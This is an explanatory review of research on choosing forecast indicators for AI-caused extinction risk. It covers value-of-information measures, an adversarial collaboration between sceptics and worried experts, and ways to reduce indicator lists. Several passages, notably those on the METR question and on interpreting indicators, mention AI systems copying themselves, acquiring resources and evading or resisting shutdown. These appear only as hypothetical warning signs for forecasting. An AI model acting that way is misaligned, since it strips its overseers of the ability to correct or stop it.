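Experts gave the questions for 2040 to 2070 an average POM of 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions. The difference is statistically significant (p = .043), and it remains if any one question or respondent is left out. The superforecasters showed no such preference. Their ratings averaged 1.5% for the later interview questions and 1.2% for the earlier ones.

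Experts rated the later events about as likely as the 2030 events, at 44% on average against 42%, but expected to learn more from them, with an average relative risk of 1.8 against 1.2. Most of the gap in POM comes from two questions, CX70 and VL70, which together account for nearly four fifths of the total POM that experts gave to later questions. Without these two, the other later questions have an average POM of about 2%, still three times the 2030 figure.

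One explanation is that seven years was too short for anything decisive to happen. Another is that most of the danger these experts expect may already have passed by 2070, so an answer that late would nearly reveal the outcome. Because POM ignores dates, an expert who used it to choose a warning sign might pick one that arrived after the disaster.

### Comparison with popular platform questions

To see whether the interviews were worth doing, McCaslin and colleagues compared thirteen questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. The superforecasters rated two of the platform questions in the main survey, and seven of the superforecasters rated the other eight in the follow-up.

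Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platform (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The highest-scoring platform question, whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence, had a POM of 0.28%. The questions of whether a language model would beat a leading grandmaster at chess and whether AI could generate a full-length film from a prompt both scored 0.00%.

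The 2030 result depends only partly on the respondent with the 25% score. If we average CX30 over the other seven superforecasters, the interview questions are still more than six times as informative. For later dates, CX50 alone accounts for about two thirds of the interview questions' total, and without it the ratio falls from eleven to between four and five.

The interview questions' advantage over the platform questions is unsurprising, since, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, platforms do not select questions for what the answers would reveal about extinction. Most of the interview questions had also been screened for informativeness, which may explain some of their advantage. The two interview questions drawn at random averaged 0.14%, almost the same as the platform questions' 0.12%, but they came from the bottom half of the list and so understate the value of an unscreened interview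 question. A fairer test would screen the platform questions the same way.

The comparison also reflects only the sceptics' views, because experts rated just two platform questions. One was STQ247, about a machine outscoring graduate students in an exam. Its POM among the four experts who saw it was 4.19%, higher than ZA50's. A full comparison by experts might have found a much smaller gap, or a gap in different places.

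### Mean, median and robustness checks

The study ranks indicators by mean POM so that unusual opinions, such as the 25% score, still count. At least three of the eight superforecasters gave CX30 a POM of zero, so its median can't be higher than about 0.8%, less than a quarter of its mean. The median measures how much a middling respondent would learn, while the mean is the average across the group. With only eight people, we can't tell whether the one who gave the 25% score represents an eighth of all superforecasters or almost none.

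McCaslin and colleagues therefore added two checks. First, they converted each person's POM scores into *z-scores*, which show how many standard deviations a question's score is above or below that person's average. This corrects for people who give high scores to everything. It also limits the effect of an extreme answer, because someone who rates thirteen questions can't give any of them a z-score above about 3.5. Second, they simulated new samples from the existing answers and counted how often each question beat the others from its period. They call this count *pairwise wins*.

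| Indicator (superforecasters) | Mean POM | Mean z-score | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CX30 | 3.55% | 0.13 | 83% |
| VL30: deep-learning revenue keeps doubling | 1.68% | −0.04 | 59% |
| CQ30 | 1.37% | 0.57 | 75% |
| CX50 | 6.34% | 0.08 | 67% |
| ZA50 | 1.59% | 0.53 | 87% |
| VL70 | 0.54% | 0.67 | 64% |

CX50 has by far the highest mean but an ordinary z-score, and it wins only two thirds of its comparisons. If a simulation draws seven forecasters at random from the original seven, allowing repeats, each one has about a 66% chance of being included. CX50 therefore probably wins when the sample includes the one forecaster who rated it very highly, and loses otherwise.

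A question can get a high z-score even if the respondent finds it nearly useless, because the z-score compares it only with the other questions that respondent rated. VL70, for example, ranks first by z-score but has a POM of only 0.54%. Z-scores are also unreliable for experts who answered only three questions. CQ30 and ZA50 do well in all three columns, so they are safer choices than the two indicators with the highest means, at least for forecasters like these.

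No difference between any two indicators was statistically significant in either group. Eight questions make 28 pairs, so McCaslin and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Among superforecasters, every corrected p-value was 1. The lowest in either group was .638, among the experts, for CX70 against HS50, a question about failing institutions. With so few people, such a strict correction would miss all but very large differences, so these results don't show that the indicators are equally good. They do mean that the order in the tables could easily change with another eight people. The comparison with platform questions could reach significance because it pooled the ratings of many questions.

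### Would the same people give the same answers?

The ranking might also change if the same eight people answered again. They had taken the quick survey two months before the main one, so McCaslin and colleagues could compare most of their scores. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between quick and careful VOI scores was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.31. Two respondents were fairly consistent, with correlations above 0.8. Five had correlations near zero or slightly below it, and data for the eighth were missing.

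Some of the changes were very large. The person whose careful answers gave CX30 a POM of 25% had given it 1.8% in the quick survey, though the wording of the question had not changed. CX30 therefore ranked first among the 2030 questions because one person changed their mind within two months. The same person's score for CQ30 fell from 43% to 1.2%, perhaps because the earlier version was an unfinished draft. VL30 came second in the main survey, although every respondent with a quick score had given it a POM of zero. It was included in the main survey only because the stand-ins for the experts ranked it first.

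Scores for later questions looked much steadier, with an overall correlation of 0.99. This is probably largely because one respondent gave CX50 a very high score both times, and a single very large score can dominate a correlation. For most of the other later questions, the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4. However, five respondents' own scores had correlations of at least 0.9, so the difference in steadiness between the two periods is probably not just an artefact.

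A low correlation between one-minute and 20-minute answers does not prove that the careful answers are unreliable. People may have reconsidered their quick answers or reacted to two months of news. But if the quick answers were poor, the screening that relied on them may have discarded better 2030 questions than it kept. If the careful answers were noisy too, the final ranking is partly due to chance. The researchers would have to ask for careful ratings twice to distinguish between these possibilities.

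There is direct evidence that the screening failed for the experts. The stand-ins' rankings of the 2030 questions had a strong negative correlation with the experts' POM scores, and EX30, a random draw from the rejected half, scored higher than four of the five questions that passed the screening. McCaslin and colleagues infer that many of the discarded 2030 questions might have outscored the average one they kept. The stand-ins' rankings matched the experts' scores moderately well on later questions. HS50, the other random draw, came last in the experts' scores, as a rejected question should if the screening works.

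More raters would help with most of these problems. When the study came out, McCaslin and colleagues posted U and four of the best indicators on Metaculus, along with paired questions on the probability of U if each indicator did or did not occur. They put similar questions on Manifold. They suspected that such complex questions would be less fun to forecast, and interest on Manifold seems to have been low. Its market for ZA50, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, showed a 66% chance with apparently eight traders. That is higher than either group's estimate in the study, but eight traders are no improvement on eight superforecasters, and a market on ZA50 alone doesn't measure its link to extinction.

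### Can one probability express ignorance?

A deeper objection is that a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for, and adding raters would not answer it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes randomness from ignorance. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that between one and four of its faces have stars. If asked for the probability of rolling a star, you might say one in three, based on the faces you have seen. Someone who had seen all six faces and counted two stars would give the same answer but know far more.

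Lohn proposes reporting three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). *Belief* is C, the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe. *Plausibility* is C + I, the portion not ruled out by the evidence against it. The probability is C ÷ (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so Belief is 1/6, Plausibility is 4/6 and the probability is 1/3.

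Lohn then applies this to the forecasts of 0.1% and 25% from the institute's project on disagreement. The sceptics might hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5. The worried group might hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. These values give the two forecasts, which differ by a factor of 250, but both groups would see the same evidence for catastrophe. They would disagree only about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants, so we can't tell whether this is what they meant.

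The objection matters for indicators because VOI depends only on changes in the probability. Suppose a worried expert starts with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, and years of research then move these to 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The research has removed the expert's near-total ignorance, but the forecast is 25% both before and after, so the VOI formula would give a gain of zero.

Other critics go further. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction by AI is too unlike past events for anyone to estimate its probability from experience, so the estimates lack the justification that policy needs. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that we can't even list the possible outcomes of advanced AI, and that probability loses much of its meaning without such a list.

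The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that every forecast of extinction risk is a subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief given the evidence. It has to be consistent with the person's other beliefs but need not match any frequency. The ratings in *Conditional Trees* require nothing more than that, since they record which events would change particular people's minds. Rating an indicator also doesn't require a full list of outcomes, because in every possible future the indicator either occurs or does not. However, forecasters cannot rate an indicator that nobody has thought of.

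If this reply is right, the ratings still describe how forecasters think, but an official has less reason to use them. It is not obvious why anyone else should care what would move a forecaster's estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the 0.1% has no good basis.

Conditional forecasts already reveal some of the ignorance that a single probability hides. In the die example, two people both say one in three, but one has seen only three faces and the other has seen all six. If someone turns over the three hidden faces, the first person will move to a figure between one in six and four in six, while the second won't move. Similarly, a forecaster whose 25% rests on ignorance should expect to move a long way as evidence comes in. They could learn a great deal and end up back at 25%, as in the example above, but they would have no reason to expect that in advance, and VOI is an average over the results they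 expect. However, conditional forecasts can only pick up ignorance that the listed indicators would reduce, and forecasters have to be honest with themselves about how far they would move.

Lohn acknowledges that the alternative has difficulties too. People would still have to put numbers on something nobody knows, and they have less practice with Belief than with probability. Combining several people's answers is also harder. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. A ranking of indicators based on these numbers might be even less stable than the one based on POM.

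Lohn wants to keep probabilities but also ask forecasters how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. A survey of indicators could easily include both questions, and according to the brief, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues have since called for more weight on alternative frameworks. The answers would be especially useful for interpreting the superforecasters' ratings. A forecaster who puts extinction at 0.1% because of strong evidence against it should need a dramatic event to change that estimate. One who gives the same figure after seeing little evidence either way might change it a lot in response to something much smaller, in which case their low scores for modest indicators would deserve a second look.

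## Choosing indicators when people disagree about the risk

Two people can both learn from an indicator and still, on average, disagree as much as before. Suppose a sceptic puts U at 1% and a worried expert puts it at 20%. Both give some event a 20% chance, and both would double their forecasts if it happened, to 2% and 40%. If it didn't happen, their forecasts would fall to 0.75% and 15%. The indicator has a POM of 1.9% for the sceptic and 5.5% for the expert, both respectable scores. But the gap between their forecasts would grow from 19 percentage points to 38 if the event happened and shrink to about 14 if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is still 19 points.

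Finding indicators that could help settle an argument therefore requires a different measure from VOI. The Forecasting Research Institute used one in its 2023 project on disagreement about AI.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents jointly test their competing views and agree beforehand which results would shift each side's views. Such projects are rare. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them. Personal conflicts were generally minor, but the projects took more work at the start than ordinary collaborations.

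Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI-caused extinction less than a 1% chance in the 2022 tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for indicators that might explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

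Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that would resolve by 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Participants then spent about an hour on each of four questions, some of them reworked from the 33. A later paper on the project, published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, also reports a second study.

This effort hardly changed anyone's forecast of U, which in this project was existential catastrophe. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

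Ignorance of the arguments can't explain a gap this large between the two groups. Some readers of the 2022 results had suspected that the sceptics had never properly heard the case for concern, but in a survey at the end of the project, members of each group summarised the other side's best arguments much as that side did. A few people still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks to reach.

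### Value of discrimination, step by step

Value of discrimination (VOD) compares two people's disagreement now with the disagreement they should expect once they know an indicator's answer. In an idealised example from the study, one forecaster puts U at 1% and another at 40%. Both would raise their forecast to 90% if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030, and both would lower it to below 1% if it didn't. They disagree about U only because the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Once they know the answer they will almost agree, so the VOD is 99.3% of its maximum.

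To calculate VOD, we first need a measure of disagreement between two forecasts, a and b. Rosenberg and colleagues ask what each person would gain, on a logarithmic score, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. Adding the two gains gives

D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

We also need a single probability for the indicator, although the two people usually give different ones. The study converts each probability to odds, multiplies the two together, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability, p. Then

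VOD = D(now) − [p × D(if yes) + (1 − p) × D(if no)]

The pair should expect to converge if VOD is positive and to diverge if it is negative. Dividing VOD by D(now) gives the share of the disagreement that they should expect the answer to remove.

The study's best converging indicator was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The figures below are for the median pair, a sceptic and a worried participant whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

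| | Now | If yes | If no | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's forecast of U | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% | |
| Yael's forecast of U | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% | |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| Disagreement D, in bits | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.33 | 1.55 |

Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which combine to 22.2%. The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 2.31 + 0.778 × 1.33, or about 1.55 bits, 5.35% less than they started with. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as narrowing the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. Averaging the gaps directly gives 21.7, so they seem to have applied the 5.35% to the gap in points. On either figure, the best indicator from two months' work would remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

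Both people would move their forecasts in the same direction, and if METR did find the dangerous abilities, they would end up further apart than they are now. They converge on average because METR is more likely not to find those abilities, which would reassure Yael a little.

The strongest diverging indicator was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The median pair for this indicator were Riley, who put U at 30%, and Claire, who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and would lower his estimate of U to 15% if it happened, which implies a rise to about 33.8% if it didn't. Claire gave the event a 1% chance and would keep the same estimate of U either way. Their combined probability for the event is 4.8%, so the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and Riley's estimate will move further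 from Claire's. The expected disagreement rises from 8.60 to 9.49 bits, an increase of 10.33%.

### Why warnings converge and reassurance diverges

Both results depend on whose probability for the indicator we use. By the averaging rule, people can't expect their own forecasts to rise or fall on average. If we use Yael's 31.5% for the METR finding, Yael's expected forecast stays at today's 22.9%, Blake's barely changes, and the expected gap is still 22.7 points. If we use Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points. The expected convergence comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that the finding is less likely than Yael thinks. Likewise, Riley expects no change in the gap with Claire, and the divergence appears only when we give weight to Claire's doubt that the researchers will relent.

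So suppose the sceptic's forecast barely changes and the worried person thinks the indicator more likely than the sceptic does. The indicator then converges if the worried person would take it as bad news, and diverges if they would take it as good news. In this study, the worried group's median probability was above the sceptics' for 30 of the 37 questions, counting the quick and careful ones together. We should therefore expect warnings to converge and reassuring events to diverge, and they mostly did. Besides the METR finding, the converging indicators included a sudden hundredfold gain in AI efficiency and a war between major powers. The diverging ones included a six-month pause in AI development, a collapse in AI investment and the adoption of policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

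This makes VOD a risky way to choose a list of indicators. It would favour warnings over reassuring events even when a reassuring event could reduce disagreement more. If the alignment researchers did halve their estimates, the gap between Riley and Claire would halve too. Neither answer to the METR question would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael nearly as much. Reporting the gap after a yes and the gap after a no separately, with each person's probability beside them, would be more useful than combining everything in one number.

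Pairs also vary a lot around the median. Matching the 11 people on each side gives 121 pairs, and for 49 of them the best converging indicator was one of the two versions of the METR question. The METR question would remove 23% of the disagreement between Riley and a sceptic called Flint, mainly because Riley gave the finding a 55% chance and Flint gave it 1%. For many other pairs it would make no difference, and a few would end up disagreeing more.

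### What each camp wanted to know

The next table gives each group's median POM for some of the indicators, and the median share of disagreement that each indicator would remove across all pairs. A minus sign means the indicator would add to the disagreement.

| Indicator (by 2030 unless stated) | Sceptics' POM | Worried group's POM | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
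| METR or similar finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is very likely by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0.00% | 2.43% | −10.33% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 0.00% | 2.04% | 2.11% |
| Accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% | −1.95% |
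| Transformative economic growth (by 2070) | 0.02% | 8.93% | −5.34% |
| US growth averages 4% or more | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |

The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technology and actual misbehaviour by AI systems, which fits their main arguments. They thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and they distrusted long chains of theory. The worried group cared more about whether anyone could solve alignment. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that, apart from each camp's interest in its own peers, the two lists of top indicators have nothing in common.

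That conclusion depends on the measure. They ranked the sceptics' indicators by raw VOI, which gives more weight to the sceptics with the highest starting forecasts. By median POM, the METR question ranks second for the sceptics, and it is also in the worried group's top five, so it could reasonably count as a shared indicator. However, the sceptics' score comes from the hour-long version, and the ten-minute version scored only 0.05%.

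Questions on several popular topics had little or no value. Six had none for the median person in either group. Four of these asked whether American growth would average at least 4% a year, whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps, whether the US government would require testing before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. The other two concerned *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and avoid shutdown. Questions about AI's skill at coding, forecasting and solving new mathematical problems scored zero for the median sceptic and less than half a percent for the median worried participant.

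Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and they noted that the United States had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s. The capability questions probably did poorly because both groups already expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Reaching a milestone on the way there is weak evidence about what they dispute, which is whether such systems would turn against people and whether people could stop them.

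Some of the zeros are due to wording. Both camps thought instrumental convergence mattered, but one question required only four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it in AI models, which a worried participant said would not be very difficult. The result is stronger evidence against that wording than against the underlying idea.

### Why so little of the gap closed

The simplest explanation is that 2030 is too early, because someone who expects the danger to arrive centuries from now won't learn much about it from events in the 2020s. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups disagreed much less about the long run. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss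 of half the population and widespread misery.

But later indicators don't necessarily help. The study's only question for 2070 was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year. It was by far the most informative question for the worried group, but it had almost no value for the sceptics, and its answer would widen the gap between the two groups. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would be good or bad news. Ten of the 22 would raise their forecasts of the risk, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some thought the growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

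The sceptics' low initial forecasts also limit how far any indicator can close the gap. By the coherence limit, a sceptic at 0.1% can't assign more than a 10% chance to news that would raise their forecast to 1%. Almost all of the expected convergence therefore has to come from the worried participants, and a few uneventful years won't lower their forecasts much. If METR finds nothing by 2030, the median worried participant would go from 25% to 22.78%.

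POM adjusts for these low starting forecasts. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's best question, the median POM was 9.5% for the sceptics and 5.3% for the worried group. Those figures are probably too high, because the highest of more than thirty rough estimates is often an overestimate. Still, the sceptics' figure is about eight times the highest median POM in their group for any one question due by 2030, and the worried group's is about twice the equivalent figure. This suggests that people in the same group, especially the sceptics, found different questions informative.

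The participants may have missed better indicators. Rosenberg and colleagues have invited readers to suggest some, though they doubt that any single question could do much to reduce such strong disagreement. To do so, a question would need two people to disagree sharply about whether the event will happen but agree about what it would mean, as the idealised pair with forecasts of 1% and 40% do. The camps often disagreed sharply about whether an event would happen (the worried group gave mandatory testing an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%), but they rarely agreed about what it would mean. A combination of events might do better, but participants forecast U on only one indicator at a time, so nobody knows how far a sceptic's forecast would move if three or four warnings came true together.

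### When the same "yes" means different things

Two people can also give different conditional forecasts because they imagine different events. If the condition is that an AI resists being shut down, a worried participant may picture a system holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a minor laboratory incident that only technically meets the criteria. Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of the study, suggested that this might explain some of the results.

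Suppose two people agree that a trivial yes would leave their forecasts unchanged and a serious yes would triple them. The sceptic thinks a yes has a 5% chance of being serious, and the worried person thinks it has a 50% chance. The sceptic's relative risk for the question is 1.1 and the worried person's is 2. They would react the same way to any actual event, even though these figures make them appear to disagree about what the evidence means.

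The METR question can be read in several ways. An AI that rented servers under several accounts, so that a new copy started whenever someone deleted an old one, might count as evading shutdown. So might one that broke into guarded data centres, which would be far more alarming. James, the only sceptic to doubt that the abilities were likely to be dangerous, pointed out that they might exist in a "Yes, but only barely" form. Worried participants also read the question differently. One would add ten percentage points to their forecast because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another would become a bit less worried because it would show that testers were good enough to catch such behaviour in time.

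One person's interpretation of an indicator can also change. The organisers asked twice about two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, the median worried participant would have put the risk at 37% if this happened. In the hour-long version the figure was 17%, so one of the group's strongest warning signs had become a reassuring one. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median is a poor guide to any one participant's view.

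A conditional forecast can also reflect both how an event would change the risk and what it would reveal about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants considered both, so we can't tell from the forecasts whether people thought an event would itself be harmful or helpful.

Tighter criteria would remove some of this confusion, but they would also make the question less likely to resolve yes. A remedy with less of a drawback would be to describe a mild and a serious way for the question to resolve yes, then ask each person how likely each version is and what their forecast of U would be if it happened. If two people gave similar forecasts for the same version, their disagreement would be about which version to expect, and events could settle that.

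### Other people's opinions as an indicator

For each camp, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts if the researchers became less worried. The worried group gave superforecasters a little more weight than this, but much less than it gave alignment researchers.

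Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw a change of opinion among trusted colleagues as a sign of strong new evidence, rather than planning to follow the crowd. That would explain the high scores, because the question covers every development that might persuade those colleagues, including those nobody thought to list. A survey can also resolve the question easily.

The question has serious weaknesses as a warning sign, though. Opinions change only after evidence arrives, so someone watching for the evidence itself would know sooner. The answer also doesn't show what changed people's minds. Gus, one of the sceptics, said that any reaction to the alignment researchers would depend on why they had changed theirs. There is also a risk of circularity, because most of the sceptics were superforecasters and their favourite question was partly about themselves. If everyone waits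 for the others to change their minds, good evidence may have no effect, and if a few people change their minds for a poor reason, the rest may treat that as new evidence.

The sceptics did not seem inclined to match their peers' forecasts fully. If the median superforecaster's forecast reached 5%, the median sceptic in the study would move only to 1%.

A question about peers is therefore best used as a check on the other indicators. If respected forecasters change their estimates a lot while no other indicator changes much, the list has probably missed something, and the next step is to ask them what it was. If two camps distrust each other, it would help to survey both. A shift among alignment researchers alone would not persuade most sceptics, but a shift in the same direction by both groups would be harder for either to dismiss.

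### Different models, different indicators

Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2023 project, and Rajashree Agrawal question whether people who disagree should use the same list of indicators. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, they argue that such people often think with different *primitives*, the basic concepts they use to understand a subject. The 2023 project gave everyone the same questions and compared the answers. This method shows which questions matter to whom, but it may force people to express their views in somebody else's terms.

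In Hickman and Agrawal's example, Arjun thinks in terms of institutional competence, so once Arjun knows how a government handled one crisis, a question about a second crisis is nearly redundant. Bernice thinks governments can be good at handling one kind of crisis and bad at another, and needs both answers. A list that suits Arjun would leave out something Bernice considers critical. Hickman and Agrawal suggest that Arjun and Bernice each draw a tree and then forecast on the other's. The comparison could show whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each event matters or how the events are related.

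The 2023 results give this argument some support. Among questions due by 2030, each person's own best question scored higher, on average, than any single question did for their group, especially among the sceptics, and members of the same camp disagreed about the direction of several updates. But careless forecasts or different readings of the wording can also produce these results, even when people share the same primitives. Hickman and Agrawal also haven't tested the exchange of trees between opponents. In the trial they describe, at a 2023 forecasting conference, half the room wrote indicators for questions such as the future share of same-sex marriages, and the other half judged them. On average, the judges found indicators from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative than those written by people.

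Separate trees would also take more work, since each new indicator needs its own criteria and forecasts from both sides. A manageable compromise would be to let each camp nominate a few indicators, have both camps forecast on all of them, and keep some that only one camp finds informative. The indicator about an accepted solution to alignment would be kept because of the worried group's scores, even though the median sceptic would learn almost nothing from it.

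## Reducing a ranked list to a small set

Someone has to monitor every indicator on a list, often for decades, so an organisation with thirteen good candidates may want to keep only three or four. Choosing the ones with the highest scores can fill most of those places with redundant indicators, because a POM score measures what a forecaster would learn from an indicator without knowing the answer to any of the others.

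### When high scorers overlap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts U at 1%, and that METR and the UK AI Security Institute both test AI models for the ability to evade shutdown. Each has a 20% chance of reporting this ability by 2035, and either report alone would raise the forecast to 3%. Each report therefore has a POM of 6.9%. But the two bodies test the same models, so they nearly always agree.

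| Who reports the ability | Chance | Share of extinctions | Forecast of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 19% | 57% | 3% |
| METR only | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| The institute only | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Neither | 79% | 37% | 0.47% |

If METR has reported the ability, the forecast is 3% whatever the institute finds. If METR hasn't, the institute's report could still raise the forecast from 0.5% to 3%, but the chance of such a report is now only 1.25%. The information a second indicator adds is the VOI of the pair minus the VOI of the indicator we already know:

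Added VOI of c₂ = VOI(c₁, c₂) − VOI(c₁)

To find the VOI of the pair, we calculate the KL divergence from the starting forecast for each of the four combinations of answers, then average the divergences, weighting each by the probability of its combination. The pair has a POM of 7.4%, so the institute's report adds only about 0.5 percentage points to METR's 6.9%.

A weaker candidate is a panel's finding that dangerous viruses have become cheap to make. It has a 50% chance of occurring and would raise the forecast only to 1.5%, so its POM is 2.4%. If its only connection with METR's report is that both are linked to extinction, adding it to that report brings the POM to 9.2%, a gain of 2.3 points. That is more than four times the gain from adding the institute's report, even though the panel's finding alone has only about a third of the POM of the institute's report.

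Overlap also causes mistakes after the events happen. A forecaster who treated the two reports as separate evidence would go from 1% to almost 9% on hearing both, when the correct forecast is still 3%.

### When weak signs are strong together

Two indicators can also be worth more together than their separate scores suggest. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins and asking whether they landed on different sides. Seeing one coin leaves the chance that they differ at 50%, but seeing both gives the answer.

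Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 1% is considering two indicators for 2040, that highly capable AI exists and that there is no accepted method of aligning it. The numbers are again invented.

| Situation in 2040 | Chance | Forecast of U |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI, no accepted method | 5% | 8% |
| Highly capable AI, accepted method | 45% | 0.64% |
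| No highly capable AI, no accepted method | 45% | 0.64% |
| No highly capable AI, accepted method | 5% | 0.4% |

Either sign alone would raise the forecast only to 1.38%, for a POM of 1.3%, but together they have a POM of 10.2%. Capable AI usually comes with a method of aligning it, and the lack of a method usually means nobody has built capable AI, which is probably how the superforecasters read CX70. Anyone choosing from a list ranked by individual score would probably have discarded both signs.

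A single question about whether both signs were present would score almost as much as two separate questions together. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions combine conditions this way. Experts who propose such combinations help find pairs that screening single events would miss.

### Choosing one at a time

A practical way to build a set is to start with the highest-scoring indicator, then re-score the others assuming the forecaster will know its answer. The indicator with the highest new score joins the set, and the process repeats. Computer scientists call this a *greedy* method because it takes the largest immediate gain at each step.

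Re-scoring requires new forecasts. If METR's report is already in the set, the forecaster must estimate how likely the virus finding would be if METR had reported the ability, and what the forecast of U would be if both had happened. Those two numbers are enough, because the averaging rule gives the matching numbers for the case where METR reports nothing. Asking for all four is still worthwhile as a consistency check.

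The number of new forecasts needed for each remaining candidate doubles with every step, from two when the set contains one indicator to four when it contains two and eight when it contains three. Choosing four indicators from thirteen this way takes 148 new forecasts from each person. A full description of all thirteen would take far more work, because k yes-or-no indicators can turn out in 2^k ways. Thirteen indicators make 8,192 scenarios, each with its own probability and its own forecast of U. At a minute per scenario, one person would need about 137 hours.

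Krause and Guestrin prove that the greedy method finds a set with at least 63% of the information in the best set of the same size, provided the indicators are related to one another only through what the forecaster wants to know. Temperature sensors can come close to meeting this condition, because their errors may be unrelated once we know the true temperatures, but extinction indicators usually won't. For example, METR and the institute would tend to agree about a model whether or not humanity later died out. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most lists of this kind, and the method can completely miss informative pairs, such as capable AI without alignment. One safeguard is to score pairs at the start. Thirteen candidates make 78 pairs, which would take 156 extra forecasts, so it makes sense to try only the pairs that someone has reason to think are informative together.

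An indicator can be very uncertain and still have little to do with the outcome, so picking the questions whose own answers are hardest to predict is an unreliable way to shorten the list. Krause and Guestrin tested this method on traffic detectors around San Francisco Bay, and the detectors it picked were slightly less informative about the traffic than detectors picked at random.

The process should stop when the next indicator adds too little to justify paying for the forecasters' time now and for monitoring and resolving the question later. If assembling the virus panel costs ten times as much as reading the institute's report, the report gives more information for the money, even though the panel adds more in total. Ranking indicators by gain divided by cost is sensible, but a cheap early choice can leave too little money for an expensive indicator that would have been worth more. Krause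 and Guestrin's stricter version guards against this by trying every possible starting set of three indicators.

POM can't be converted into money, so deciding when to stop adding indicators takes judgement. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) notes that a test can cost more than any result could be worth. It also shows that someone may need several observations before changing a decision, so the next two indicators may be useful together even if the next one alone adds little.

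The same paper distinguishes a fixed set from a plan in which each choice depends on earlier answers. In the capable-AI example, an organisation could wait until such AI exists before paying for a survey about alignment methods. It would skip the survey in half of all cases and lose almost no information, because without capable AI the survey's answer would barely change the forecast.

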